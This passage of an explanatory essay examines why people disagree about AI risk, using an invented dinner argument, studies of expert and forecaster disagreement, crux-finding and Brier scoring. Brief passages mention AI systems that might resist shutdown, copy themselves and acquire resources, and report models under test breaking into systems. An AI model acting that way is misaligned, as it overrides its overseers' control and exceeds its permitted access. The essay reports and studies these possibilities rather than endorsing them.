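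Few if any of these experiments concern AI. Most are about things like rain, football and exams, where people are used to hearing forecasts and soon find out whether the forecasts were right. The researchers also disagree about what the pronoun conveys. Fox and Ülkümen think it marks a statement as subjective or objective, while Juanchich and colleagues think it also signals whether the speaker attributes the uncertainty to herself or to the world. The experiments make it plausible that wording affects how people hear a claim about AI, but they don't show that wording makes people accuse each other.

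### Rewriting an argument about AI

People can use "I" and "it" as a reminder to ask whose claim they are hearing. Suppose Leila and Owen argue over dinner about a researcher's warning that AI is dangerous. She says AI is very dangerous and that the people building it admit this. He says the warning was marketing. She answers that anyone who has looked at the evidence can see the danger, so he must be protecting his shares in AI companies. He tells her that nobody can know where AI is heading, and that she has joined a cult.

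The table rewrites each claim to say who holds it and on what grounds.

| What they said | Who believes what, and why |
|---|---|
| "AI is very dangerous." | Leila has a credence of 63 per cent that AI will cause a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2050. Before the warning, her credence was 30 per cent. |
| "The people building it admit this." | One researcher said that he believes it. Leila thinks he would be four times as likely to say so if it were true, because he was risking his career. |
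| "The warning was marketing." | Owen doesn't know why the researcher spoke. He thinks that companies with harmless products gain from such talk and that those with dangerous ones suppress it, so his credence fell from 30 per cent to 18. |
| "Anyone who has looked at the evidence can see the danger." | Leila has read reports of AI systems breaking into companies' computers. She hasn't asked whether Owen has read them. |
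| "You're protecting your shares." | Leila suspects that Owen's investments affect his judgement. Her only evidence is that he has some. |
| "Nobody can know where AI is heading." | Owen can't think of a test that would settle the question in the next few years. |
| "You've joined a cult." | Owen can't see how a sensible person could get to 63 per cent. He hasn't asked Leila how she did. |

The rewritten version is duller and contains things that Leila and Owen would probably rather not say, but it gives them something to look into. They both started from 30 per cent, so their whole disagreement comes from how they interpreted the warning. They could find out whether the researcher gained or lost by speaking, and how AI companies have treated other employees who gave warnings. Suppose they decide that he was one and a half times as likely to speak out if the danger was real as if it was not.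 Both should then multiply their original odds of 3 to 7 by 1.5, which gives a credence of 39 per cent.

They might not get that far if Leila had started at 60 per cent and Owen at 5, and neither could say what these figures were based on. Naming the holder of each belief would then only make the gap clearer. Rewriting the claims this way also can't expose a liar, who can say "I believe" as easily as anyone else. Leila's suspicion about the shares might be correct, but she could now test it, for example by asking Owen what he thought about AI before he bought them, or by checking whether he doubts warnings about companies in which he has no money.

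Even if they both reached 39 per cent, they could still want different laws. Leila might support a ten-year pause in AI development because she thinks nobody has the right to expose strangers to such a risk without their consent. Owen's daughter has a disease that AI research might help cure, and he might give more weight to patients who would die during the pause. They could agree on how many people each policy would probably save and still disagree about what governments owe those people.

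## What studies of disagreement about AI have found

Leila and Owen are invented, and real disputes about AI may not work like theirs. If confusion about probability is a main obstacle to agreement, people who avoid that confusion should agree much more than people who don't. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly, but some have analyzed what each side says, and others have paid opponents to argue with each other for two months.

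### What the two sides contradict each other about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. Language models summarized what guests said about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026, and broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

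The models also sorted the premises by type. Factual premises concern what is or was the case, forecasts what will be, causal premises what leads to what, definitional premises what a word covers, and evaluative premises what is good or bad.

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The researchers then used the models to find the premises that clashed and identify the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't depend on any other.

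| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up two thirds of the root disagreements but only about two fifths of the premises. Definitions make up a small and roughly equal share of both.

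One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose published estimates of the risk are about as far apart as any. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models traced their dispute to three questions: whether superhuman AI will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is informative when there is no second chance. The two men could agree that every probability is a credence and still disagree about all three questions.

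This is good evidence that much of the dispute is about how the world works. It is weaker evidence about the mind projection fallacy, because none of the five types corresponds to it. When a guest says that AI's future is unknowable, the sentence has the grammatical form of a factual claim. One root of the disagreement the models found between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky was whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content, which is the charge of unfalsifiability again. The models labelled it factual. Koçak and colleagues chose the label "evaluative" for a dispute between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom over whether certain probabilities were valid at all. They concede that their categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

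Some of the factual and evaluative disagreements in the table may therefore be about what kind of claim a forecast is. Even if all of them were, the disagreements about causal claims and forecasts would remain. But a forecast can also rest on the fallacy, as when someone expects AI to be safe because nobody can show that it is dangerous. The table can't show how often this happens.

Before counting disagreements, the method also excludes any pair whose conclusions one person could consistently hold, and it doesn't treat two statements about what is merely possible as a clash. This excluded 18 per cent of the pairs about existential risk, 63 per cent of those about jobs and 74 per cent of those about AI companions. People who sound like opponents therefore often don't contradict each other, though this is much less common when the subject is extinction.

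The 4 per cent figure for definitions may be too low. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them, and the models have little to compare when a guest never explains what he means by "superintelligence". Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted from the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models had classified the disagreements.

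### What experts know, and what they picture

People on each side tend to assume that the other side hasn't done the reading, as naive realism would predict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found some support for this. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied.

Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents pictured AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others pictured an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, the academics averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, and the safety researchers averaged 1.29. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the academics averaged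 3.27 and the safety researchers 1.57.

The respondents who worried least also knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Of all the experts, 63 per cent had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to seek power. (The paper's summary says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. That can't be right if, as the paper's own table implies, 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.)

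Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts. But unfamiliarity with these concepts may not be why sceptics are unworried, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it, and safety researchers use the concepts at work. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

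The two camps were less separate than their pictures of AI suggest. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

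*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* tried to remove misunderstandings before measuring disagreement. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

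Experts in the study disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level, 5, even though their typical ratings of expected harm clustered around the middle level, 3. This is possible because different spreads of points can have the same average. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 expects an average severity of 3. So does a colleague who puts 60 points on level 3, 20 on level 1 and 20 on level 5, which amounts to a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about dangers with no past cases, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals, than about dangers with a track record, such as cybercrime.

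That pattern fits a real difference in credences, since data on frequencies pull people's estimates together and people without such data fall back on judgement. But some of the split may come from experts interpreting the question differently. The catastrophic level covered the worldwide collapse of democracy as well as mass deaths and huge financial losses, so two experts could have had different disasters in mind. The experts interpreted the question about one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, so differently that the team left the answers out of its main charts.

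The experts' average probability of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are. The study warns that such figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so it is a mistake to read them as measurements of the next five years.

### Two months of organized argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most direct work on whether argument leads people to agree. In its tournament from June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts estimated risks to humanity and had incentives to write arguments that would persuade one another, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent probability of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent probability of causing extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per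 cent.

Critics of the tournament, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had too many other questions to discuss. The institute therefore ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

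Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI took part in the study. Everyone answered the same question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it wiped out humanity or caused a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars. The participants debated online and in video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, including a course of reading on the case for concern, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

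The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which the sceptics had not argued. The odds implied by the two final medians still differed by a factor of about 200.

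Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the lists closely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics had read the material that many of Field's respondents hadn't, and it hardly changed their views. There was also little bad feeling between the groups. Seven sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not.

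The sceptics and the concerned still disagreed when the question used a less strict definition of catastrophe. The median probability for the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years was 1 per cent among the sceptics and 32 per cent among the concerned. The strict definition therefore doesn't explain the disagreement either, although some sceptics thought that AI might kill most people but that killing everyone would be too hard.

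The groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent probability that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent probability, and the concerned participants 40 per cent, that at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, would occur within the next thousand years. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

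The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants thought first of the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived on their continents. They also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more than the sceptics did. In Bayesian terms, the groups had different starting odds and gave the same arguments different likelihood ratios, and eight weeks of discussion changed neither very much.

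Some remarks came close to treating ignorance as evidence. One sceptic thought it "just as possible/probable that AI becomes benevolent as it does malevolent". When asked for the best argument on the other side, the same sceptic wrote that we don't know what such an AI could do and should therefore prepare for the worst. But the first remark would support a fairly high credence in danger rather than a low one. The report also gives no indication that reasoning of this kind produced the gap.

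People can disagree enormously about AI even when they use numbers, share a definition and, in the superforecasters' case, have long practice in treating probabilities as their own estimates, so the mind projection fallacy isn't needed to produce the disagreement. A sample of 22 people chosen for their opposed views and willingness to cooperate can't show how often the fallacy divides people elsewhere.

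Small shifts in belief are not unusual in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave answers that the study classed as complicated. Several in the last group said the work had shown when each theory holds.

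### The search for cruxes

The 2023 participants also looked for cruxes, especially questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four. Each forecaster estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

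One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about a twentieth on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to do better. Nadia thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that testers will find such an AI. She will put the probability of catastrophe at 30 per cent if they do and 15 per cent if they don't, so she now puts it at 24 per cent. Tom thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they will find one. He will put the probability of catastrophe at 3 per cent if they do and 0.5 per cent if they don't, so he now puts it at 1 per cent. The gap between them is 23 percentage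 points, and it will grow to 27 if testers find such an AI or shrink to 14.5 if they don't. A bystander who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that testers will find one therefore expects a gap of 19.5 points.

The expected gap shrinks only because Nadia and Tom expect different test results. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, neither would expect their own credence to move on average, so the expected gap couldn't shrink. In the real study, as in the 2022 tournament, the two groups often made similar predictions about the next few years.

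A low estimate also limits how far someone can expect it to rise. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent can't consistently give more than a 10 per cent probability to reaching 1 per cent later, because that alone would put her present estimate above 0.1 per cent. The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their estimates. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The economic effects of AI, though often debated, mattered little to either group's estimate.

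Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people also read the questions differently. Given a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine one defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory result that meets the wording on a technicality. They would then assign different likelihood ratios to the same "yes". This confusion is unrelated to the mind projection fallacy, and careful wording could reduce it.

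For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of important new evidence than simply follow their friends.

Some evidence of the kind the sceptics asked for came in the summer of 2026, when models being tested broke into systems. These break-ins are closer to a demonstration than anything the participants could cite in 2023, although breaking into a system is not the same as surviving and spreading outside it.

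### Keeping score

When people make many forecasts of events that soon happen or don't, others can check how well they use their credences. A common measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better.

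Suppose three people forecast four events, of which the first two happen.

| | Event 1 (happened) | Event 2 (happened) | Event 3 (did not) | Event 4 (did not) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Karl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Joan | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Mei's penalties are 0.04, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.075. Joan was almost perfect on three events, but she was confidently wrong about the fourth and received a penalty of 0.64 for it. Karl always said 0.5, which gives anyone a penalty of 0.25.

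The score rewards honesty. If Mei's credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7, but 0.25 for exaggerating to 0.9. The score compares what she believed with what happened and needs no "true" probability, so even someone who thinks probabilities exist only in minds can use it to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

Readers can judge a forecaster's record properly only if the forecaster states probabilities. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions in public, which few commentators do. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. But nobody can say whether 48 per cent is a good record without knowing how confident the writers were, because it would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoided this problem by choosing five feats that it gave AI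 about an 80 per cent chance of achieving by the end of the year, and five harder ones that it gave about a 20 per cent chance. If those probabilities are good, AI should achieve about four of the first group and one of the second.

Forecasters have a mixed record on AI progress, and most of their errors have been underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low.

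The participants in the 2022 tournament did much worse. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The tournament's short-range forecasts were checked in September 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a second-hand account, the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to the benchmark results that occurred. Someone who gives 9.7 per cent to a single event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.82, far worse than Karl's.

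In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and only the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed 100 billion in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but his own forecast was also far too low. He had predicted a top score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent in September.

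The claim about "almost everyone" depends somewhat on whose forecasts are counted, since the median forecast in Epoch AI's comparison was 40 per cent on FrontierMath a year earlier than Todd's date. Still, several groups made the same error over several years, which counts against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly. The error is also a reason to be cautious about reputations, because superforecasters earned theirs mainly on questions about politics and world events, and their skill didn't carry over well even to AI questions only a few years ahead.

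### From next year to the next century

People who were right to expect fast AI progress are not necessarily right about its dangers. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about what goals a more capable AI would have, or whether people could correct them, so someone who predicted every score correctly could still overestimate or underestimate the danger. In the 2023 study, both groups expected very capable AI this century, but their estimates of the danger to humanity differed two-hundredfold.

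Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from short-range questions. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock and colleagues have also studied forecasts over 25 years. On at least some kinds of question, experts did better at that range than a simple extrapolation from past frequencies, but they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts to 2100.

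The Brier score can't make up for this. If humanity survives the century, a forecaster who gave extinction a 20 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.04 on that question, and one who gave it 0.12 per cent gets almost none. Averaged with a hundred other questions, that penalty adds only about 0.0004 to the first forecaster's score. Survival is also only slight evidence that the second forecaster was wiser, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.25.

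Conditional forecasts partly avoid the problem. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative a crux can be with a concerned participant who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent. She gives some encouraging event a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her forecast of catastrophe to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7 per cent. In 2030, other people can score her forecast of the event and check whether she changes her mind as she said she would. If she keeps finding reasons to stay at 25 per cent, she will have shown that the event was never a crux for her.

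They still can't check whether the final figure of 6.2 per cent was right. The same limit applies to the conditional forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which were 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. By 2031, readers should know which condition was met. If progress has been rapid, nobody will ever be able to score the 2 per cent forecast, and nobody will be able to score the 10 per cent forecast until the end of the century.
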